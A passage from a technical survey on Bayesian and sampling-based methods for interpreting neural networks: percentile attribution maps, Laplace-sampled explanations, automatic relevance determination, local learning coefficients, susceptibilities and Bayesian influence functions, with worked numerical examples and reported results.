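| Network D | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Intersection | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Union | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

All four networks rely on pixel 1, and each also relies on either pixel 2 or pixel 3. The intersection correctly includes pixel 1 but drops the other two, although every network relies on one of them. The union makes all three pixels look important together, although no network in the sample relies on all three. Its scores add up to 1.7, compared with 1 for each network.

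The average map is a correct map of the four networks' averaged output, although it doesn't match any of the four networks either. Bykov and colleagues prove that the average map is correct in this sense almost everywhere for gradients, integrated gradients and the basic form of LRP in ReLU networks. They have no such result for the percentile maps, which describe the spread at each pixel but not how the pixels vary together.

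To recover some of that structure, they group similar maps and average within each group. In the example, this would give $(0.6,\,0.45,\,-0.05)$ and $(0.5,\,-0.05,\,0.55)$, which a reader can recognise as two ways of reaching the same answer. For one picture of trousers, grouping the gradient maps from a dropout network produced seven clusters.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues have become more cautious about what such clusters mean. In the first version of their paper (2021), they wrote that they had uncovered several different prediction strategies inside Bayesian networks. The published version repeats this in places, but it also calls the clustering exploratory and does not assume that a cluster corresponds to a separate peak of the posterior. This caution is sensible because a clustering algorithm can divide a continuous range of maps into groups with no real gap between them.

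### Tests against objects of known position

To test whether the combined maps locate the right pixels, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs. Only the digit helps predict the label, so a good map should concentrate on it. They used LRP on 10,000 test images, with 100 maps for each, and compared three sources of sampled networks: 100 separately trained networks, a Laplace approximation and dropout.

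Each cell below gives two scores. AUC is the probability that a random digit pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. Mass is the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit, which would be 0.25 for a random map.

| Map | Ensemble: AUC, mass | Laplace: AUC, mass | Dropout: AUC, mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network at the mean weights | – | 0.54, 0.85 | 0.53, 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.85 | 0.51, 0.91 |
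| Intersection | 0.16, 1.00 | 0.15, 0.78 | 0.17, 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88, 0.77 | 0.86, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.87 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union covers more of the object and that positive relevance in an intersection map nearly always lies on the object. The mass scores support the second conclusion for the ensemble and dropout, but with the Laplace approximation, the intersection scored worse than the single network. Its score had a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.41 across images, almost the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1 with that mean. The score must therefore have been close to 1 for most images and close to 0 for about a fifth of them, probably because no digit pixel in that fifth had positive relevance in 95% of the maps.

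An AUC of 0.16 means that the intersection usually ranked digit pixels below the background. The union, with an AUC of 0.88, ranked them above it about as often. Both scores would be expected if the maps simply varied most on the digit. Suppose relevance is normally distributed around zero everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1 on the digit and 0.1 on the background. The 95th percentiles are then about 1.64 and 0.16, so the union ranks the digit first. The 5th percentiles are about −1.64 and −0.16, so the intersection ranks it last.

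LRP gives many digit pixels large positive or negative scores and most background pixels scores near zero, so ignoring the signs in a single network's map might also have found the digit. The published comparison does not include this method, so it's unclear how much of the union's advantage comes from the distribution over weights. The result also shows that pixels whose relevance varies between maps can still be important, since in this case the maps disagreed most about the pixels that determined the label.

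Bykov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical test. They trained a network to recognise cancer in image patches from 200 lung-cancer cases, and it classified 87% of the test patches correctly. In locating malignant cells that pathologists had marked, the single network's map had an AUC of 0.653 and the average map 0.664. The AUC of the percentile maps rose steadily, from 0.596 at the 1st percentile to 0.718 at the 95th and 0.720 at the 99th. The 99th-percentile map therefore scored about 0.07 higher than the single network's, but scores varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.17.

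They recommend high percentiles for screening, where missing a small tumour is serious, and low percentiles for identifying the tissue most likely to be cancerous. The experiment gives some support for using high percentiles in screening. The evidence for low percentiles comes from the digits, because on the tissue images the 5th-percentile map located malignant cells less well than an ordinary map did.

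### Whether the maps describe the network

A relevance map that highlights the object in an image doesn't necessarily show how the network classified it. Some image classifiers recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark that appears on many horse pictures. An accurate relevance map for such a classifier should highlight the watermark, but it would then score lower on a test that measures how much of the relevance falls on the horse.

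Bykov and colleagues also examined this case and found that the watermark had high relevance even in the 5th-percentile map, so nearly all the sampled networks used it. This is evidence that the watermark's relevance was not an accident of one map. However, earlier researchers had already found the watermark by studying attribution maps, so discovering it did not require a distribution.

A direct test of faithfulness is to delete parts of the input in order of relevance and measure how quickly the predicted probability falls. Bykov and colleagues did not use such tests because, they argued, these suit methods with one explanation per prediction. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) used deletion tests on a network that classifies faults in the mains voltage, such as a sag (a temporary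 drop) or a swell (a temporary rise). They generated the recordings, each with 640 measurements covering ten cycles, so they knew exactly where each fault was.

Their maps come from occlusion. A window one cycle long moves along the recording in 73 steps, and each step replaces the signal in the window with zeros. Repeating this for 100 networks from a Laplace approximation takes 7,400 predictions per recording, counting one prediction per network on the intact signal. On 300 recordings, they got these results:

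| Map | Relevance on the fault | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 0.669 | 0.294 | 0.450 | 0.220 |
| Average | 0.669 | 0.263 | 0.461 | 0.159 |
| 5th percentile | 0.688 | 0.294 | 0.453 | 0.167 |
| 95th percentile | 0.663 | 0.270 | 0.459 | 0.175 |

Insertion reverses the deletion test by restoring the most relevant parts to a blank signal. Rank agreement is the correlation between each window's relevance and the drop in probability when only that window is blanked.

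Of these maps, the 5th-percentile map located faults best, but its deletion score matched that of the trained network's own map. The average map improved the deletion score and slightly improved the insertion score, but had the lowest rank agreement. So a percentile map can look better to an engineer who knows where the fault is, even if it doesn't explain the classifier's decision any better.

Fault location improved slightly on the full test sets, where the share of relevance on the fault rose from 0.671 to 0.691 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.018 to 0.022). The gain was much larger for sags, from 0.580 to 0.643 at the 5th percentile, and for swells, from 0.449 to 0.612 at the 25th. For interruptions, where the voltage falls almost to zero, every percentile did worse than the ordinary map. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing a near-zero signal with zeros changes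 almost nothing, and sampling more networks cannot fix that.

### Unstable explanations, and what the spread measures

Chen and colleagues show three sampled networks that all correctly label a recording as containing both flicker and a sag. The map for one network attributes the decision to the sag, another to the flicker, and the third to both. Anyone who saw only one map could easily mistake it for the whole explanation, and warning readers of this is probably the best reason to compute several.

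The apparent instability of the explanations depends on how far the sampled weights are from the trained ones, and Chen and colleagues set this distance by tuning. Their Laplace approximation keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, multiplies it by $10^{11}$ and adds a prior precision of $10^5$. They chose both values so that sampled networks would match the trained network's accuracy and confidence on held-out data. Under Bayes' rule, the multiplier would be 1 if the curvature is summed over the training examples, or 12,960, the number of examples, if it is averaged. With their settings, no weight can have a standard deviation above $1/\sqrt{10^5}\approx0.003$. As with a cold posterior, the standard deviations no longer follow from the stated model and data.

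Chen and colleagues also report a guarantee that another draw will fall between the 5th and 95th of 100 sorted scores with probability $90/101\approx0.89$. The guarantee holds for draws from the same approximate posterior, but not for draws from the exact posterior or for a network retrained from scratch. Drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error, and raising the number from 10 to 200 changed the average share of relevance on the fault by less than 0.005.

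Adding noise to the recordings did widen the spread, but the spread didn't always grow as errors increased. Accuracy fell from 98% on clean signals to 50%, 30% and 12% as the noise increased, while the average width of the 90% band went from 0.117 to 0.138, 0.134 and 0.155. An operator who watched only the band would have seen it narrow slightly while accuracy dropped from 50% to 30%.

The spread of the maps also doesn't explain why a prediction is uncertain. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) addresses this by tracing the predictive uncertainty back through every sampled network to the pixels, and it requires the pixels' shares to add up to the total. In the earlier example of three networks whose disagreement about a cat came to 0.35 bits, the shares for epistemic uncertainty would add up to 0.35 bits. If a blurred ear had a large share,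 the user would know to photograph it again.

### Deep ensembles and human readers

An ensemble of separately trained networks can produce a distribution of maps without a distribution over weights. In the digit experiment, the ensemble's intersection and union maps did at least as well as the Laplace versions on both scores. However, the ensemble had 100 networks, far more than most users could train.

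On the voltage recordings, an ensemble of five networks did worse than the single trained network:

| Source of networks | Relevance on the fault: average, 5th percentile | Overlap with the fault: average, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 0.671 | 0.718 |
| Laplace | –, 0.691 | 0.700, 0.710 |
| Dropout | 0.628, 0.654 | 0.688, 0.658 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.625, 0.642 | 0.699, 0.674 |

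Chen and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members use different features of the signal, so combining their maps blurs the location, while Laplace samples stay close to one network and mostly behave like it. They add that ensembles located features best in other work that used a smaller classifier and average maps. With five members, the "5th percentile" is also just the lowest of five values.

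If their explanation is right, the ensemble's poor score contains information that the Laplace maps lack. Laplace samples show whether the explanation for a network's decision stays the same under small changes to its weights, which is useful to an engineer who has to explain a past decision by the network in use. An ensemble shows whether retraining would produce a network whose decisions have different explanations, which matters more to a scientist studying the phenomenon. Close agreement among Laplace samples does not indicate whether retrained networks would agree.

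Location and deletion scores do not measure whether people make better decisions with several maps than with one. Bykov and colleagues predict that their maps will speed up diagnosis and make pathologists less likely to overlook something, but they leave a full evaluation with human users outside the scope of their work. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022) classified regions of the ocean by their dynamics and compared the explanations from two attribution methods with intuition from physical theory. This comparison tests whether an explanation makes sense to an expert. To test whether several maps improve diagnosis, a study would have to give some pathologists the single map and others the percentile maps, then count the errors in each group.

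### Parameters with a physical meaning

A designer can avoid attribution maps by making the parameters themselves readable, as McCulloch and Kuhl did with weights that measure stiffness. They stretched five specimens of surgical mesh in each of two orientations and recorded 7,500 stresses in total.

They wrote each weight as a mean $\mu_i$ times a random factor, with the factors jointly Gaussian around 1. If $c_i$ is the average contribution of term $i$ to the stress and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the factors, then

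$$\text{mean stress}=\sum_i c_i,\qquad \text{variance}=\sum_{i,j}c_i\,\Sigma_{ij}\,c_j .$$

They fitted the means and covariances by maximum likelihood, with no prior on the weights and no posterior. The spread is variation between specimens, so testing more specimens would not shrink it.

The correlations affect the uncertainty in the predicted stress. In the fitted model, two of the terms have relative widths of 1 and 0.49 and a correlation of −0.78. If each contributes 10 kPa on average, the standard deviation of the stress is 6.9 kPa with the correlation and 11.1 kPa if the terms are treated as independent. In an experiment where the contributions had opposite signs, the same correlation would increase the variance. A model with correlations can therefore be precise for some ways of stretching the mesh and uncertain for others, as needed to fit the data. The correlated model had a lower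 loss on held-out curves than the independent model (4.340 against 4.452) and used four terms instead of five.

A real material's energy requires non-negative weights, but a Gaussian always allows some negative values. McCulloch and Kuhl therefore limited each weight's width to no more than its mean, which keeps the probability of a negative weight to at most about 16%. The four fitted stiffnesses were $777\pm777$, $38\pm38$, $19\pm19$ and $26{,}278\pm12{,}783$ kPa. The first three widths are at the limit, so the width in $38\pm38$ mostly reflects the constraint rather than how much the mesh varies.

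The stiffness values also depend on what the model assumes about correlations. The coefficient of the term for stretching along the mesh's stiffest fibres was $20\pm20$ kPa in the independent model and $38\pm38$ kPa in the correlated one. This coefficient is the term's stiffness at small stretches, so changing the statistical assumptions nearly doubled a physical quantity on the same data. The held-out curves come from the same specimens as the training curves, so they can't be used to determine which value is better for new material.

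Ordinary constitutive networks have the same kind of terms but give each weight a single value, and McCulloch and Kuhl call the models found that way interpretable too. They did not fit one to the mesh data for comparison, but a coefficient of 38 kPa on the fibre term would mean the same thing without the "±38". The distribution adds a prediction of how specimens differ, but it also makes the model harder to read. By McCulloch and Kuhl's formula, four correlated terms require 18 parameters and five independent terms require 15, and they describe the correlated model as less interpretable for that reason.

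### Learning how much each input matters

In most problems nobody knows the right terms in advance, but the inputs still have names. In the 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal developed automatic relevance determination, which attaches the uncertainty to the inputs. All the first-layer weights that leave input $i$ share one prior width, $\tau_i$:

$$w_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau_i^2)\quad\text{for every hidden unit } j .$$

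The data determine $\tau_i$. If an input is useless, the fit shrinks its $\tau_i$ towards zero, which forces all of that input's weights towards zero. MacKay chose the $\tau_i$ values that maximise $p(D)$, the probability of the data with the weights averaged out, and Neal sampled the $\tau_i$ along with the weights.

The one-weight linear model shows how this works. Let $\hat w$ be the least-squares estimate and $S$ the sum of the squared inputs, with noise variance 1. Before seeing the data, the model expects $\hat w$ to be Gaussian around zero with variance $\tau^2+1/S$. The value of $\tau$ that makes the observed estimate most probable satisfies

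$$\tau^2=\max\big(0,\;\hat w^2-1/S\big).$$

With $S=99$, an estimate of 2 gives $\tau\approx2.0$, while an estimate of 0.05 gives $\tau=0$, which removes the input. The threshold for keeping an input is one standard error, about 0.1. This is lenient, because an input with no effect passes about 32% of the time, although $\tau$ is then usually small.

$\tau_i$ applies to all the weights leaving an input, so it keeps its meaning when hidden units swap places, unlike the width of a single weight. In Ahamed's earthquake network, it would have given one number for each physical quantity instead of the map of widths.

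The size of an input's weights depends on its units and the shape of its effect, as well as the effect's strength. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres makes its weights a thousand times smaller, so inputs must be on comparable scales before their weights can be compared. Even then, an input with a weak but sharply curved effect may need larger weights than one with a strong straight-line effect.

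Duplicated inputs are harder to deal with. If two inputs are identical, the output of the linear model depends only on $w_1+w_2$, whose prior variance is $\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2$. If the estimate of $\sqrt{\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2}$ is 2, then $(\tau_1,\tau_2)=(2.0,\,0)$ and $(1.41,\,1.41)$ explain the data equally well. Maximising $p(D)$ can therefore make one copy look essential and the other irrelevant, even though the data don't favour either. Sampling the $\tau_i$, as Neal did, can at least show that the division between them is uncertain.

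A point-estimate version of the model is easy to build by training a single network with a penalty on the combined size of the weights leaving each input. This penalty can set all the weights of an unhelpful input to zero, which produces the same list of relevant inputs. So the model is readable because its weights are grouped by input. Averaging over the weights provides a way to choose the penalty strength for each input without testing many values on held-out data. MacKay's $\tau_i$ are themselves point estimates.

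Additive networks go further by giving each input a small network of its own and adding the outputs:

$$f(x)=c+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots$$

A reader can plot $g_1$ as a curve, for instance of predicted risk against age, without looking at the weights inside it. Training by point estimates gives one curve per input. Sampling the weights gives many curves per input. For age, these might run close together between 40 and 70 and spread apart above 90, where the data contain few patients. A reader can see from the spread which parts of the curve to trust, which is close to what proponents hoped to learn from the widths of individual weight distributions. However, the method requires an additive model. If a drug helps young patients and harms old ones, no sum of separate curves for drug and age can represent that, and the sampled curves may still lie close together.

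## Sampling around one trained network to study its structure

An additive network is readable because someone gave it that form before training. Developers don't build language models that way, so anyone who wants to understand one has to start from its trained weights, $w^*$. Sampling around $w^*$ can still help. A researcher moves the weights a short distance in many random directions, favouring those that keep the loss low, and records how the loss changes. The results describe how the whole network, or one component, responds to small disturbances, but they don't include a width for any single weight.

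Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, sample from

$$p(w)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss over $n$ examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss counts. The term with $\gamma$ is a restraint that makes distant weights improbable. Langevin sampling draws from this distribution by repeating the step

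$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[-n\beta\nabla L_n(w_t)+\gamma(w^*-w_t)\Big]+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The noise pushes the weights away from $w^*$, while the slope of the loss and the restraint pull them back. To save time, the sampler estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples.

### Why it helps to stay close

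In the earlier example, two hidden units have weights near 3 and −1. Swapping them moves the weights from $(3,-1)$ to $(-1,3)$, a squared distance of 32. With $\gamma=1$, the restraint alone makes the swapped point $e^{16}$, or about nine million, times less probable than the original. The samples therefore keep the units in one arrangement, which sampling the whole posterior, as global HMC does, cannot guarantee. The restraint also keeps attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones, from swapping places within a layer.

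Sampling around one trained network avoids most of the permutation problem. Two units with nearly equal weights can still swap, however, and the unit labels apply only to that network. Rescaling and redundancy also remain problems, because they allow small continuous changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. Lau and colleagues estimate a quantity that measures how much of this freedom a network has.

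### The local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient by

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[L_n(w)\big]-L_n(w^*)\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\ln n},$$

where the average runs over the sampled weights. With 10,000 examples, $\ln n\approx9.21$ and $n\beta\approx1{,}086$. If the sampled networks have an average loss 0.02 above that of the trained network, the estimate is about 21.7. A regular model, in which the data pin down every parameter, has a coefficient of half its number of parameters, so with 1,000 parameters it would be 500.

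The factor $n\beta$ turns the extra loss into a rough count of constrained directions. Suppose the loss rises as $\tfrac12hv^2$ when the weights move a distance $v$ in some direction. The samples have variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$ in that direction, which therefore contributes

$$n\beta\cdot\frac h2\cdot\frac{1}{n\beta h+\gamma}=\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

A steep direction contributes almost ½ and a flat one contributes 0, so about 43 steep directions would give an estimate of 21.7. In the earlier example of a hundred weights that affect the output only through their sum, the coefficient is ½, because only one direction changes the loss. Unlike the marginal widths, the coefficient shows that the data constrain one combination of the weights, though it doesn't identify the combination.

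The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters the data cannot all identify. The theory concerns the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the data after averaging over the weights. Near $w^*$,

$$-\ln\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,p(w)\,dw\ \approx\ nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n .$$

Here $nL_n(w^*)$ measures the fit, and $\lambda\ln n$ is a penalty for complexity. In the example above, the penalty is about 200 nats for the network and 4,605 for the regular model. Watanabe showed in 2013 that sampling with $\beta=1/\ln n$ makes the average of $nL_n$ match the free energy in its leading terms. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ from that average and dividing by $\ln n$ then gives $\lambda$. This $\beta$ spreads the samples out more than the ordinary posterior would, which is the opposite of what a cold posterior does. Lau and colleagues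 conjecture, but have not proved, that the restraint leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable values of $\gamma$.

The coefficient also describes how the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases, which is roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, these weights fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, the area shrinks more slowly, like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so many more nearby weights still have low loss when $\varepsilon$ is small.

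A low coefficient doesn't mean that the function itself is simple. Lau and colleagues give the example

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ returns its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=0$ the squared error of the lookup table grows like $w^{16}$, which gives it a coefficient of 1/16. The coefficient of $f_1$, at $w=1$, is 1/2. By this measure the random table is the simpler solution, because this particular model has more settings that come close to it.

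Researchers checked the estimator on deep linear networks, for which the exact coefficients are known. The estimates followed the exact values in randomly generated networks with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters. They also stayed accurate when sampling started from a solution found by training. This is good evidence that the estimator can work at scale, at least for networks whose output is a linear function of the input.

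Nobody knows the true coefficient for an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, so estimates can only be compared with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, though the training loss reached zero in most runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also presents the coefficient as a way to distinguish networks with similar training losses.

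### Attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the method to single components. Their language model consisted almost entirely of two layers with eight attention heads each. To measure one head, they sampled only that head's weights and held all other weights at their trained values. They repeated this at many points during training to produce a curve for each head.

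Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by behaviour. Some attend to the previous word or the current one. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" appeared earlier in a text, they help the model predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. The remaining heads mostly help with common word combinations, which Wang and colleagues call multigrams. When a clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their curves alone, the groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow a simple rule such as induction, while heads with high coefficients had memorised more multigrams.

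The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient at the end of training, but on computer code one had a much higher coefficient. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each induction head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. As predicted, these involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher coefficient on code.

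The curves also helped Wang and colleagues find a circuit, a group of components that work together. Partway through training, some first-layer heads seemed to start losing information about simple multigrams. The researchers suspected that these heads had started passing information to second-layer heads, including one that matches brackets. To test this, they replaced the first-layer heads' output with its average, but only in the input to the bracket-matching head. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the stage of training when they expected the circuit to form.

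This is better evidence than a plot of widths because it includes predictions that an intervention could have refuted. However, the interventions established what the heads do, while the coefficients indicated where to look, mainly through their changes during training. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. They also trust the ordering of the heads more than the estimated values, since the true coefficients are unknown.

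### Susceptibilities

A coefficient gives one number per head. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, get a more detailed picture by asking how a head would respond to a small change in the data. They replace a fraction $h$ of the data with text of another kind, such as legal documents, and define the susceptibility of component $C$ as

$$\chi^C=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb E[\phi_C]\Big|_{h=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;L'-L\big).$$

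Here $L$ is the loss on the original data and $L'$ the loss on the new text. $\phi_C$ is the increase in $L$ when only the weights in $C$ move. Since the covariance uses samples from the original distribution, nobody has to retrain the model or resample it for each kind of text. For a single token $y$ after a context $x$, with loss $\ell_{xy}$, the formula becomes

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big).$$

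The samples contain this information because a change in the weights can leave the overall loss almost unchanged while affecting different texts in opposite ways. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives the example of a change that improves predictions on code and worsens them on poetry.

Suppose three sampled changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. In the same three samples, the loss is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on token A and 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 on token B. With the average over the two tokens subtracted, the susceptibilities are about −0.0013 for A and +0.0013 for B. Damaging the head makes A harder to predict and B easier, so Baker and colleagues would say that the head "expresses" A and "suppresses" B.

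They applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. This produced a table with a row for every token and a column for every head. They summarised the table using principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation. They report that these patterns separate the induction heads from the multigram heads, which agrees with earlier work on the same kind of model.

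The first pattern accounted for 95.3% of the variation in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The heads' responses therefore varied mostly together, and any distinction that appears only in the second layer's later patterns is based on less than 1% of that layer's variation. The susceptibilities of individual tokens also correlated very little with the change in loss after disabling a head. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that disabling heads, the most familiar test, doesn't confirm the token-level results.

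*Patterning* (2026) compares susceptibilities across seven models, including some whose training was meant to strengthen or repress induction. In the models meant to have stronger induction, the susceptibilities for induction patterns were about as large as in the baseline but grew at a different rate during training. Someone who examined only the finished models could have missed this effect of the training.

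### Bayesian influence functions

The same kind of covariance can connect a prediction to individual training examples. Let $\phi(w)$ be any quantity of interest, such as the loss on one question, and let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on training example $i$. Giving that example slightly more weight, $\varepsilon$, multiplies the posterior by $e^{-\varepsilon\ell_i(w)}$. Differentiating the average of $\phi$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives the Bayesian influence function,

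$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\varepsilon}\mathbb E[\phi]\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi(w),\;\ell_i(w)\big),$$

for $\beta=1$. Other values of $\beta$ only multiply the result by a constant.

We can check this on the one-weight linear model, which had posterior mean 2 and variance 0.01. Take a training example with input 3 and output 7, where the model predicts 6. The formula gives an increase of $1\times3\times5\times0.01=0.15$ in the prediction at $x=5$ if a second copy of this example is added. Refitting the model with the extra copy raises the prediction from 10 to 10.138, an increase of 0.138. The two differ slightly because the formula describes a very small change in how heavily the example is counted, and a whole extra copy is a larger change.

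Classical influence functions address the same question using the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the example where only the sum of two weights matters, the Hessian has no inverse, and the same problem arises in deep networks. Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by estimating the covariance from restrained samples around one trained network. They report that their estimator handles models with billions of parameters and matches the best classical methods. It is most efficient when a researcher has only a few specific questions, because the classical methods require a large upfront computation.

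Estimates of this kind are noisy. Even with 100 independent samples, an estimated correlation has a typical error of about 0.1. In a dataset of millions, most examples probably correlate much more weakly than that with any one prediction. The method also predicts only how this network's neighbourhood would shift without the example, and a network trained from scratch without it could end up somewhere else.

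### Step size, restraint and cost

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights don't have time to spread out, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the run fails. They recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising and discarding the samples drawn before that point. A level loss is necessary for convergence but doesn't prove it, since the sampler can stay in one part of the neighbourhood and miss the rest.

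*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the restraint must let the samples cover the minimum under study but keep them out of neighbouring minima. With 10,000 examples, a direction of curvature $h=0.001$ contributes 0.26 to the coefficient when $\gamma=1$, but only 0.005 when $\gamma=100$. Raising $\gamma$ can therefore greatly reduce the estimate even if the network is unchanged, so comparisons between heads or networks make sense only at the same settings.

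An estimate takes roughly as much compute as training for the same number of steps. In one image-classifier experiment, training took 30,000 steps with 512 images per step. Each estimate took 3,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, or about 40% as many images as the whole training run. Lau and colleagues made an estimate every 1,000 training steps, so a complete curve took about twelve times as many images as training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects to this amount of computation and to the "ad-hoc localizing term", and proposes a measure of volume that needs only a few samples.

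### A larger model with a known circuit

Timaeus, a research organisation, and its collaborators did much of this work. The detailed studies of heads used very small models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) cite more recent applications to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers. They point out that nobody had independently worked out the mechanisms inside models at this scale, so the estimates could not be checked against them.

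To provide such a check, they studied how Pythia-1B, an openly available language model, closes nested brackets. They used interventions to identify 26 of its 144 components as the circuit for this task. They estimated each component's coefficient and compared it with the effect of removing that component's output. On artificial bracket strings the rank correlation was 0.64, fairly strong agreement for two quite different measurements. On natural text it was only 0.16, and −0.18 among the attention heads alone. The natural-text figures are less certain because the sample contained just 177 closing brackets, but they give no reason to expect the agreement to carry over.

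At these settings, the estimates also had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, a standard measure of total curvature that is simpler to calculate. This is because, in the formula for one direction, the contribution is about $n\beta h/2\gamma$ when $n\beta h$ is much smaller than $\gamma$, so the estimate is roughly proportional to the sum of the curvatures.

Sampling with a larger $\beta$ would bring the estimate closer to a count of constrained directions, but such a count doesn't measure importance. Ji and colleagues give the example of a component whose output is $s\theta$, where $\theta=1$ after training. Its coefficient is ½ for every positive $s$, but removing it has an effect of $s^2/2$, which can be very small or very large. They also calculated such a count from the curvatures in Pythia-1B. Changes in the count during training had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes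 in the effect of removing a circuit component.

The usual Langevin sampler did badly in this model. With $\gamma=100$ and 160 steps, the accumulated noise at the smaller of two step sizes moved each weight by about three times its typical size, and no run stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases because the sampler found weights with a lower loss on brackets than the trained model. Keeping the weights close enough required $\gamma\approx700{,}000$, a restraint so strong that the loss had almost no influence on the samples.

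This was a hard test for the sampler. The theory requires the weights to be at a minimum of the loss, but Pythia's developers trained it on general text, so its weights are not at a minimum of the loss on brackets. Ji and colleagues also used 160 steps, while Lau and colleagues used thousands. The result doesn't refute the findings of Wang and colleagues, who took most of their measurements on the kind of text their model had learned from. For their own comparison with the circuit, Ji and colleagues measured the change from the trained model's predictions, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum. They also used a sampler with an accept-or-reject step.

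The agreement also depended on how they measured distance between weights. They had scaled each disturbance to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they used the same absolute scale for all weights, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on artificial strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the size of the disturbances, so it's unclear which difference mattered. The estimates are therefore sensitive to choices that don't affect the exact coefficient.

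Redundancy can make these estimates misleading, as it does in pruning. The eight heads in Pythia's first layer share a role, and removing all of them together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. Over the course of training, the sum of the heads' curvatures correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). When Ji and colleagues sampled the eight heads jointly, the coefficient was 3.90, compared with 4.14 for the sum of the separate estimates. The joint coefficient is slightly lower because the heads constrain some of the same directions, but the difference is a poor measure of how much the model depends on them as a group.

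## Sampling-based generative models as an alternative

Ji and colleagues sampled slightly perturbed copies of Pythia-1B, each as hard to interpret as the original. Generative models, which produce new examples of some kind of object, offer other things to sample: complete networks, hidden variables inside a network with fixed weights, or structures and explanations. Whether anyone can interpret a sample depends largely on what it consists of.

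| What is random | One sample | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights of a network | A complete network | No more easily than any trained network |
| Hidden variables, with fixed weights | A list of numbers, and the image or text they produce | The output, yes; the numbers, only sometimes |
| A structure or explanation | A causal graph or a set of sentences | Yes, if its parts have a known meaning |

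### Generating whole networks

A hypernetwork outputs the weights of another network. If its input is random noise, each draw produces a complete set of weights. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) describes how the resulting networks can serve as an ensemble. One can also train such a generator to imitate the posterior. In *Uncertainty quantification of neural network models of evolving processes via Langevin sampling* (2025), a network learns the slope of the log posterior, and Langevin sampling uses this slope to generate weights. Unlike a mean-field fit, this kind of generator can reproduce dependencies between weights.

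Many newer generators learn from saved networks instead. Researchers train a collection of networks, save their weights and treat each set of weights as one training example, much as an image generator treats a picture. One method, flow matching, works like this:

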